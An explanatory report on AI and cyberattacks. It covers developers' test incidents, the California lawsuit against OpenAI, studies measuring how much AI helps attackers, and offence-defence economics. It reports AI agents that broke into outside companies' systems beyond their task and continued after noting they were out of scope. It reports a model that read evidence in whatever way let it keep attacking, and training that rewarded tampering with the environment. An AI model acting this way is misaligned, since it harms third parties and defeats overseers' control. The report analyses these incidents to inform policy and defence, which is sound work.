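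On 5 August Meta became the third large developer to report such a case. The company blamed a testing partner's error, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). The partner was Irregular, which had also run the test environment in Anthropic's three original cases. Meta disclosed very little else, and *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) calls its statement "very brief and vague". In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and demanded federal standards for such tests, including a duty to disclose incidents.

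The UK's AISI has also reported an incident from its testing of Mythos 5. The tests that all these organisations ran to measure their models' dangers were themselves dangerous.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the suit claims that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices, in breach of the state's unfair competition law, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a whole community shares. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, but had made only 27 of them public.

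Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The state is also seeking a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it is suing. The total would be trivial for 80 incidents but could be large if a court counted each misleading statement to each customer as a separate violation.

California argues in its lawsuit that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out the company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards.

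This is a reasonable complaint about fairness but a weak defence against the charge that the problem was foreseeable, because a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee. However, when the industry knew also matters, and Anthropic found its own cases only after OpenAI's announcement. The warnings inside OpenAI in May and June are stronger evidence for California's case. No court has yet tested any of the allegations.

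### Misuse, negligence or something else?

These incidents don't fit the usual meaning of misuse, because nobody at the companies wanted to attack the victims. Many critics see them as negligence. Woodward and Rogoyski object to headlines saying OpenAI's models had "gone rogue", because the phrase draws attention away from the people who switched off safeguards and relied on inadequate isolation. They think the models followed their instructions, which were to find complicated routes through computer systems. The Iowa Attorney General's Office, part of a coalition of states that demanded answers from OpenAI, said the company had "so badly managed" a security test that its tool attacked another company. Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that Bonta rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" at the press conference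 on the lawsuit.

The critics are right about who should be held responsible for the damage, but the claim that the models only followed instructions now looks weak. OpenAI had asked its agents to exploit particular flaws in particular programs. As the public broadcaster KQED put it, the models "were told to hack" but not to break into another company's servers. Some of the models noted this difference in their reasoning and continued anyway.

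In July, Anthropic argued that its cases were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude had reason to think everything it encountered was part of the exercise. It withdrew this view in a later assessment, after restarting Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 given the same evidence without the earlier history were much more likely to conclude that it came from a real system. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue the task.

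In a simulated replica of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, they always wrote that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case, so the figures may not carry over to real systems.

The attacks on outsiders resulted both from a fault in the models' behaviour and from company decisions that made the attacks possible. The behaviour itself had partly human causes. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind its research model had reinforced attempts to probe and tamper with the environment. California's complaint cites the models' cheating and deception as reasons why OpenAI should have guarded them better.

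These cases are still worth separating from misuse because the remedies differ. Banning accounts and checking customers' identities don't help when the developer itself is running the model. Isolation and live monitoring would have helped much more. Anthropic believes none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

The boundary may also be unclear in deliberate attacks. Saito and colleagues consider a civilian volunteer in a war who gives an autonomous hacking system a goal and leaves it to run. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection from attack while they directly take part in the fighting, and one test is whether their act causes harm in "one causal step". Here the system makes the harmful decisions after the volunteer has gone. Saito and colleagues conclude that the existing rules would treat the volunteer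 much like a weapons researcher, even though the volunteer wanted the harm.

### What public reporting misses

Victims don't always notice an attack. Anthropic tried to contact the organisations that Claude had entered and was able to reach two. Neither had detected anything, and they would probably never have learned of the break-ins otherwise. Anthropic's first search of its records missed the January incident, which came to light in August. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious, but it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious.

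Few outside organisations have similar records, and nobody has them for an open-weight model running on an attacker's own hardware. If attackers move to open-weight models, developers could report fewer cases while the number of attacks rises.

It is very hard to prove that AI played a part in an attack without seeing the attacker's requests to a model. According to Hackread's *Google Says Hackers Used AI to Develop a Zero-Day Exploit*, Google inferred AI use from clues in the exploit's code, and could say only that Mythos Preview was unlikely to be the model used. A more careful criminal could have removed such clues. Investigators can also overestimate AI's role, because programmers increasingly write all kinds of code with AI, and traces of it in an attack don't show that the attacker depended on it.

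Incident databases have these problems too, along with some others. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents that has at least two entries on the Meta case, both with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) records harm to property because the model altered another company's systems. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) states that no damage occurred. Anyone counting entries would count this break-in twice and could classify it as either harmful or harmless.

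Most of what the public knows comes from companies that have products to sell. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some announcements about dangerous models serve to attract attention and investment, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* asks whether that disclosure reflected real worry or was marketing. Anthropic used its report on GTG-1002 to argue that defenders need AI such as Claude, and Google also sells security products. But companies also have reasons to keep quiet, as OpenAI's lawsuit shows. A company might therefore exaggerate what criminals do with its models and play down what the models do by themselves.

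The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents of this kind systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigation. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI used it only internally.

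## How much does AI add to what attackers could already do?

Tests and incidents show what AI models can do, but many attackers could have done the same things without AI. Uplift is therefore the difference between an attacker's results with a model and the same attacker's results by other means.

A model's benchmark score doesn't measure how much the model adds to what an attacker could already do. In a hypothetical example, a model working alone solves 70 of 100 hacking tasks. An expert solves 90 without the model and 93 with it, so the expert's uplift is 3 tasks. A novice solves 10 without the model and 60 with it, an uplift of 50. The novice falls short of the model's 70 because they sometimes misunderstand its answers or give up too early. If the novice could have paid someone to solve 45 of the tasks, the uplift over hired help would be only 15.

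The harm also depends on more than whether attackers can complete a task. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the yearly damage from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. If AI raised all four by 50%, the damage would be about five times as high (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 5.1). An experiment that measured only the chance of success would show only a 50% increase.

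### Experiments with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give a model to some people, withhold it from similar people, and set both groups the same tasks. Very few studies have done this for cyberattacks.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), an early Meta study now mainly of historical interest, tested 62 of the company's employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI and then an hour on a different one with Meta's Llama 3 405B. With the model, novices completed 22% more phases of the attack and experts 6% fewer, but results varied so much between people that both differences could be due to chance. Everyone also used the model second, so the novices may have improved because they had just practised.

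AISI later commissioned a larger and better-designed study from the research organisation RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly gave half of 157 participants access to leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest of three attack chains, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

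Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that AI made no difference. Suppose that in a hypothetical study, 16 of 40 novices finished with AI and 9 of 40 finished without it. Even if the model were useless, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Researchers therefore couldn't rule out chance, but they also couldn't rule out a large benefit from AI.

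AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think it gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Half of the participants with AI had a request refused because of the models' safeguards, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The study therefore measured uplift with safeguards on, and a model that never refused might have helped more.

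*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) found a much bigger effect. The researchers recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by penetration-testing experience. One randomly chosen person in each pair could use Claude Code running a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while the other had no AI. Everyone had eight hours to find and demonstrate weaknesses in identical copies of a test network, and security experts scored each finding by severity. The researchers also let the same AI agent attack the network once by itself.

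| | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Best individual score | 135 | 158 | – |
| Found weaknesses inside the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be luck. But the highest score came from someone working without AI.

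The agent alone scored higher than the average person using it, but it found weaknesses only in the outer part of the network and never got further. When people worked with the agent, they stepped in more after the first break-in than at any other stage, most often to tell it what to do next but also to restrict or stop it. One run by one agent is weak evidence, but it suggests that human judgement still helped after the first break-in, at least with this model.

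Yu and colleagues' later study may have found more uplift than RAND's because it used better AI, or because the two studies were designed differently. RAND's participants used chatbots, while Yu and colleagues provided an agent that could run commands itself. RAND also counted completed attack chains, while Yu and colleagues gave credit for each weakness, so smaller improvements could show up in their scores.

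### Competitions against people

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, entered GPT-5 in three live capture-the-flag hacking competitions. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that it came 25th in the qualifying round of ASIS CTF, one of the hardest contests of the year, ahead of 93% of the 368 teams that solved at least one challenge. It also beat about 90% of teams in each of the other two contests. The researchers did little more than give GPT-5 the challenges and sometimes show it an error message. The organisers had written the challenges for these events, so GPT-5 can't have memorised the answers.

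Reworr and colleagues describe this as beating 93% of humans, but the entrants were teams, and many were probably far from elite. The team ranked third in the world finished one place above GPT-5, so a single contest is an unreliable measure of ability, even for the best teams. Some of the other teams may also have used AI, as the researchers saw at least a quarter of participants do at a different event.

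A competition also leaves out much of what makes crime difficult. The organisers choose the target and guarantee that it has a flaw. Contestants don't have to avoid getting caught or turn what they find into money. And the ranking compares GPT-5 with the teams, so it doesn't show how much better any team would have done with GPT-5's help.

NeuroGrid, a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, came closer to measuring that. Of the teams that attempted at least one of its 36 challenges, 958 worked without AI and 120 used AI agents under human supervision, according to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*. According to *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026), the gain in tasks completed was up to 1.4 times overall and 4.1 times among elite teams, while less-skilled teams benefited less.

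In RAND's results, by contrast, novices seemed to gain more. One explanation is that the NeuroGrid teams chose which group to join, so the elite teams using AI may have been stronger to begin with. Hack The Box also has an interest in the result, since it addresses its report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, to corporate security chiefs, who are potential customers. But both patterns could be real, because experts have little room to improve on easy tasks, and novices may not know how to use a good suggestion on hard ones.

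### When the person is the weak link

Several results suggest that people limited how well the models performed. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) followed 41 participants, mostly undergraduates, through a 24-hour contest. All of them had an AI assistant, so the study can't measure how much AI helped, but it recorded what they asked for. They often failed because they gave the model poor instructions or left out information it needed. Some less experienced participants kept repeating their request, hoping for a better answer. The researchers also had AI agents attempt the same challenges on their own, and the best agent scored enough points for second place.

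If this is common, experiments with chatbots underestimate how much a novice could gain from an agent that needs little direction. RAND's follow-up study, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, supports this. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave RAND's challenges to Claude Code, using Anthropic models publicly available in April 2026. It solved every one in less than an hour, including those that almost nobody had solved in eight hours with a 2025 chatbot. The instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the supervisor only had to deal with stuck processes.

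Because the tasks stayed the same, these results are strong evidence that AI's potential to help novice attackers grew a lot in under a year. They are weaker evidence of how much AI helps actual novices, since none took part. There were also no defenders, and one model saved time by building on what another had left on the target.

Most other tests of models alone, including Zero Energy, lack even this comparison with people. Murray and colleagues tried to fill such gaps by asking experts to convert benchmark scores into estimates of real-world harm. Nine experts did this for one type of attack, and language models simulating experts did it for the rest. The estimates showed uplift from 2025 AI in seven of nine scenarios, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The human experts disagreed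 most about quantities that laboratory experiments don't measure, such as the number of attackers and attempts.

Incident reports are the best evidence that people use AI in attacks, but the weakest evidence of how much it helps them. In these cases, including GTG-1002, nobody knows how well the same attackers would have done without AI.

### Skill, speed, scale and cost

The experiments mostly concern skill, and their results are clearest for people who already have some. Experienced users seemed to get more out of even the strongest models of spring 2026. Axios reported in *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) that companies trying Mythos Preview and OpenAI's security model found they might still need experienced people to get good results. GPT-6.2 Astra's later success on Zero Energy makes it doubtful that this will last long.

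The evidence on speed is weaker. In RAND's first study, novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. These figures could be too low, because AI may have enabled some slower novices to finish who would otherwise have given up, which would lower the average speed of the group with AI.

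In Palisade's comparison, GPT-5 solved one cryptography challenge in 35 minutes, while the median human team took almost six hours and the fastest took 25 minutes. Palisade timed the teams from the moment the challenge appeared, so the six hours include any time a team spent on other challenges or asleep.

An attacker who works faster can also attack more victims, but none of these experiments measured how many one person could attack. In the closest result, Yu and colleagues' participants found weaknesses on an average of 5.7 systems with AI and 2.6 without it. Most other evidence about scale comes from real attacks and the security industry. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) covers research released around that summer's Black Hat security conference. The research found that AI was making cyber activity faster and more extensive without replacing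 the usual methods.

In RAND's follow-up, the AI cost less than $20 in total for all the challenges, and the agent that would have come second in the university contest cost $96.32. A skilled person's time would cost far more. However, these sums cover only the model's work on targets that someone else chose, and a criminal has other expenses.

### What still limits attackers

Breaking into a computer earns nothing by itself. Someone who steals a database needs a buyer. A ransomware gang has to negotiate with the victim, collect the payment and spend it without being identified, and most victims in Verizon's data refused to pay.

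In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched underground forums for signs that AI was changing cybercrime. They analysed about 98,000 AI-related discussions from November 2022 to December 2025, read about 3,200 of them closely, and later added data up to July 2026. They found that novices had gained little from AI coding tools, partly because the forums already offered ready-made scripts. More skilled members mainly used AI for ordinary programming. The biggest effects were on spam websites, fake social media accounts and some romance scams, which were already highly automated and earned little per victim.

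According to Hughes and colleagues, criminals who want to expand often struggle with the boring parts of the business, such as administration, dealing with customers and cashing out. Many forum members started using Claude for coding in early 2026. Since then, members have often announced finishing a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

Attackers are also limited by their access to victims and to AI models. Criminals can buy a way into a company's network, but they have to find a seller and trust that the access works. The most capable models come with safeguards, and forum members have complained since 2024 that it is hard to find a workaround that lasts more than a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that even imperfect safeguards add enough trouble and expense to hold back large-scale misuse. Good open-weight models would remove much of this obstacle.

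Attackers also need to stay hidden, which an AI agent can make harder. In Yu and colleagues' study, participants with AI made 505 attempts to test systems they had no permission to touch, compared with 8 by those without AI. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but the problem was common. Criminals have no permission to attack any system, but an agent that strays beyond their chosen target could set off alarms or disrupt a hospital and attract far more police attention than they wanted.

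Fear of being caught also limits attackers, and AI does little to reduce it. With each additional victim, an attacker has another chance to make a mistake that leads the police to them. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no record with a developer, but can still be caught collecting the money.

These limits apply mainly to criminals. A state intelligence service doesn't need to sell what it steals, and its staff rarely face arrest at home. Secrecy matters more to it than to most criminals, but apart from that, technical work accounts for more of what limits it. The forum study can't show how much AI helps state services. It also misses private criminal groups, which may be using AI successfully without saying so. Hughes and colleagues reply that a really useful method would normally produce a public market in guides and services, and they found little sign of one for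 AI-driven hacking.

### Familiar weaknesses, cheaper labour

Those who doubt that AI currently helps attackers much point to how intrusions usually happen. Woodward and Rogoyski state that most successful intrusions still result from basic security failings, such as unpatched flaws and default passwords. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password gains nothing from a model that finds zero-days. Hughes and colleagues sum up their advice to governments and industry as "don't panic".

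*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI helps attackers by lowering labour costs. Skilled attackers are scarce, so they concentrate on valuable victims or widely used software. An AI agent can try thousands of neglected targets cheaply, and it doesn't have to be an expert or succeed often to make a profit.

Suppose an attempted attack costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. A success brings in a payment *V*, which costs *h* to collect. The expected profit is *p*(*V* − *h*) − *c*, so an attack is profitable on average only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*V* − *h*).

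To use invented numbers, suppose a small business would pay an attacker $5,000 and collecting the money costs $1,000. If each attempt takes $10,000 of skilled labour, the attacker loses money even if every attempt succeeds. If an AI agent does the work for $50, the attacks are profitable if more than one in 80 succeeds. But if collecting the money costs $4,900, more than half of the agent's attempts have to succeed.

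Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether AI also makes it easier to collect the money. There is some evidence that it can. The criminal who extorted 17 organisations in 2025 had Claude work out the demands and draft the ransom notes. Moving the money and avoiding the police are harder to automate with AI. Competition could also reduce how much criminals earn from each victim. Members of the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied describe falling earnings from some types of fraud as more people automate them.

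The reply does expose a gap in the sceptics' argument. If AI let a gang attack a thousand companies instead of 20, it could still do so entirely through old flaws, so the methods attackers use can't show how much AI is helping them. Measuring that would require knowing whether AI is increasing the number of attacks, and whether attackers are reaching small organisations that previously weren't worth the effort.

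Zhuo and colleagues provide no such figures because they wrote a position paper, which argues that defenders should build their own hacking agents. The sceptics have better evidence about ordinary cybercrime up to mid-2026. But their forum data end in July, almost two months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and about four months before Kimi K3.1 Pro became available to download.

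## Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Cheaper labour also helps defenders. In 2026 they have found enormous numbers of flaws but have been much slower to repair them. So far AI seems to help organisations that can repair their systems quickly, and it probably leaves the rest more exposed than before.

### One way in, many steps after it

Slayton's 2017 article *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* argues that the balance between attackers and defenders depends on what a particular attack is worth to each side and what it costs them, and that the costs depend heavily on skill and management. Two hospitals can run identical software, yet one may be much harder to attack because it keeps track of its machines and updates them. Many analysts believe that attackers have a built-in advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to guard everything. Slayton considers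 this too simple. *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton's summary of the article for the Belfer Center, attributes the attackers' apparent advantage mainly to their simpler goals and to poor management by defenders.

The "one way in" argument also covers only the break-in, and defenders can still stop the attack at any later step. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) lists nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. These include both the claim that attackers need to succeed only once and the claim that they must get through every defence. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some of the arguments and weaken others, and concludes that there is no single answer for the whole field.

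Lohn also argues that attackers have an advantage because defence requires reliability, which matters a lot for AI agents. A criminal loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital can't let an agent reconfigure its patient-record system if one change in a hundred takes the system down. Attackers can therefore start using an unreliable model sooner than defenders can.

### Finding your own flaws first

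Defenders can search code for flaws before attackers have seen it, as Google's Big Sleep did when it caught a flaw in SQLite before the affected code was officially released. Whether this is enough depends on how thoroughly both sides search. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) describes a 2019 result by Garfinkel and Dafoe that extra investment tends to help attackers when both sides invest little, and defenders when both invest a lot.

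Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same chance, *p*, of finding any one of them, independently of each other. Attackers can use the flaws they find that defenders haven't fixed. If defenders fix every flaw they find, attackers can use 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*) flaws on average. If defenders fix only half of the flaws they find, the average is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*/2).

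| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws attackers can use if defenders repair all they find | Flaws attackers can use if defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

When attackers and defenders both get better at finding vulnerabilities, attackers benefit at first. Further improvement eventually leaves them almost nothing to exploit if defenders repair everything they find, but attackers keep gaining if defenders repair only half.

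In practice, two sides with similar models would often find the same flaws, so whoever searches first gains more than the table suggests. This is why a developer might give defenders early access to a strong model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But real software keeps changing, and each update can add new flaws.

### Organisations that can't keep up

Murphy and Stone object that the debate assumes defenders will respond to a growing threat, when many won't or can't. They call these defenders "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have too few security staff and install patches late. They cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks and 40% had adopted two-factor authentication.

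Until now this was often a reasonable gamble, because there were too few skilled attackers to reach most vulnerable companies. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make it riskier by lowering the cost of each attack and shortening the time between a flaw's announcement and a working exploit.

The main example is Equifax, a US credit-reporting company, which shows that a trailing-edge organisation can be large. In March 2017 the US government warned Equifax about a serious flaw in a widely used web component. Staff patched the systems they knew about within days but missed one old web application. In May, attackers got in through that application and stole records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax took 76 days to notice the intrusion. An internal audit had recommended a complete inventory of the company's systems years before the breach, but Equifax never finished it.

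AI might well have found the forgotten application, because a model can go through network traffic and logs to list every machine and program in use. But every company's network is different, so someone has to adapt the tool to each one and pay to keep it running. Companies also tend to spend on security only after an attack. If many are attacked at once, they will compete for the same few specialists.

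### What defenders have gained so far

DARPA, the US military's research agency, spent two years running the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition to build systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that 42 teams competed and seven reached the final in August 2025. Each finalist had $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of AI credits, and its system ran on its own for about 143 hours on real open-source programs. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most modelled on old ones. Teams could earn up to six points for a patch and at most two for proof of a flaw.

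DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing AI systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% in the semi-final a year earlier. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and wrote patches for 11 of them. They submitted patches in 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

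These totals combine seven systems, so a company that runs only one should expect lower totals. The organisers also supplied ready-made entry points for testing each program, and no maintainer had to review the patches and take responsibility for them. On the other hand, the models are now more than a year out of date. The runner-up, the security company Trail of Bits, deliberately avoided the most expensive reasoning models, which suggests that defenders don't always need the best model.

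Project Glasswing, the Anthropic programme that gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, began in April 2026 with about 50 partners. After a month, Anthropic reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 serious ones. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare.

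Outsiders can't check most of these results. *Glasswing* (2026), from the German AI news site KIberblick, points out that Anthropic's public ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly repair in their own products. Anthropic also didn't say how many flaws the partners had repaired in total. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, which suggests that repairs may have sped up.

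AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a smaller test in more detail. AISI tested several leading models on a copy of its own research platform, which runs in Amazon's cloud. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data. One found a five-step route for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed the route, and they closed it. The two-week exercise cost less than £1,000 in tokens.

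Staff time was the larger cost. Models that only read the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of these described deliberate design choices or problems that another part of the system already prevented. Only AISI's most experienced engineers could tell which flaws were real, so the method that looked cheapest took the most staff time, and a small organisation may have no engineers with that experience.

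AISI's basic commercial alarm system detected none of the agents' activity, while a more advanced one flagged some of it.

On day-to-day defence, Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 IBM study in which organisations that extensively used AI and automation in security saved over $2 million per breach on average. These organisations are probably also richer and better run, so AI may explain only part of the saving.

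### More flaws than people can repair

Most publicly reported flaws get a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, or CVE. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). The total for all of 2025 was 48,150. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

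Part of the growth may come from record-keeping. According to Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. The tracker counted 57,883 entries in the first eight months of the year, or about 7,000 a month. If its count is comparable with the November ones, about 16,000 entries a month have been added since August.

In May, Anthropic reported that Oracle was finding and fixing software flaws several times faster than before, and that Microsoft expected the number of new patches it releases to keep growing for some time.

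Open-source projects have done much worse at fixing reported flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) covers VulnCheck's November review of Anthropic's ledger. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, so only about 4% had a recorded repair. The backlog was also growing. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) counted 26,153 findings and 202 fixes. By November, findings had risen by almost 12,000 to 37,966, while fixes had risen by 15 to 217, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

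Comparing the number of fixes with all 37,966 findings is too harsh, because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has told them about, and outside experts had reviewed only 6,376 of the findings. The experts judged 6,009 of those to be valid, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

The 4% may be too low, since Anthropic had warned in May that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. At the end of November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gave a higher figure from Anthropic of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 reported flaws. That is about 12%, so most of the flaws still had no confirmed patch. The number of confirmed patches had been 217 a month earlier, and the increase may come mostly from better counting.

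In May, Anthropic said repairs were slow because people have to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, and design a patch that doesn't break anything else. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-generated bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported. Companies using Anthropic's scanning product had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code.

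Anthropic sometimes sends unchecked vulnerability reports to maintainers who have agreed to receive them. VulnCheck objects that Anthropic's open-source scanner shifts the work of checking onto maintainers. curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

Researchers have traditionally given maintainers about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. A shorter wait makes sense if attackers can soon find the same flaw, because secrecy then protects users for less time. But researchers could end up publishing flaws that overloaded volunteers haven't yet fixed.

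Users still have to install the patch, and a full fix took a median of 43 days in Verizon's data. Yet 71% of exploitation starts within a week of disclosure, according to research by the security company Rapid7 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

### Do twice as many flaws mean twice as many attacks?

VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws and that this share is stable. Even with a stable share, doubling the total from 50,000 to 100,000 flaws would double the number exploited from 700 to 1,400.

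VulnCheck's *1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. If about half of the flaws published in 2025 appeared in the first half of that year, 1.9% is roughly 460 flaws. On that estimate, the number of newly exploited flaws rose by less than a tenth, while the number published rose by nearly half. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in 2025 (194) and 2024 (196).

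This suggests that attackers already had enough flaws to exploit. If labour is what limits them, another 50,000 known flaws won't help them much until AI also reduces the work needed to exploit them. By July, AI had reduced that work less than the headlines implied. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was still helping people find flaws more than exploit them.

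However, those data end in June, before the autumn surge and the release of GPT-6 Astra. If the share was still 1.4% in November, attackers had newly exploited about 1,400 flaws in 2026, about 60% more than the 884 VulnCheck recorded in all of 2025.

Some sources give a much higher share. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* puts it at 5–6% historically but doesn't explain the figure. The difference probably comes from what people count:

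- CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* reports a share of 1%, because it covers only flaws published in 2025 that attackers exploited before the year ended. There were 422.
- VulnCheck's 884 also includes older flaws that it first listed as exploited in 2025. Dividing by that year's new entries gives about 1.8%.
- A study that follows the same flaws for many years would find a higher share, because attackers start using some of them long after publication. The 5–6% is probably a figure of this kind.

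The measured share of flaws that attackers exploit also depends on who is tracking them. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes eight flaws in medical software that VulnCheck saw attackers exploit, none of which appeared in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. Whatever the true share is, doubling the total number of flaws doubles the number exploited only if that share stays the same.

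None of these figures measures the number of victims. One exploited flaw might let attackers into a single company or thousands. Murphy and Stone predict more attacks on more organisations, so a steady number of exploited flaws neither confirms nor refutes their prediction.

### Large software companies

Large software companies are probably better off with AI than without it, even now. They control their own code, can search it for flaws before release and employ engineers to fix it. When they patch a cloud service, every customer gets the fix at once.

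A software company's patches can still help attackers find similar flaws. In 2025 Microsoft patched a flaw in SharePoint, its file-sharing product, and within days Chinese state hackers were exploiting a similar flaw that was still unpatched. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make this kind of attack easier. Customers who run such products on their own machines also have to install each update themselves, so many can stay vulnerable even when a company fixes its software promptly.

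### Hospitals and small firms

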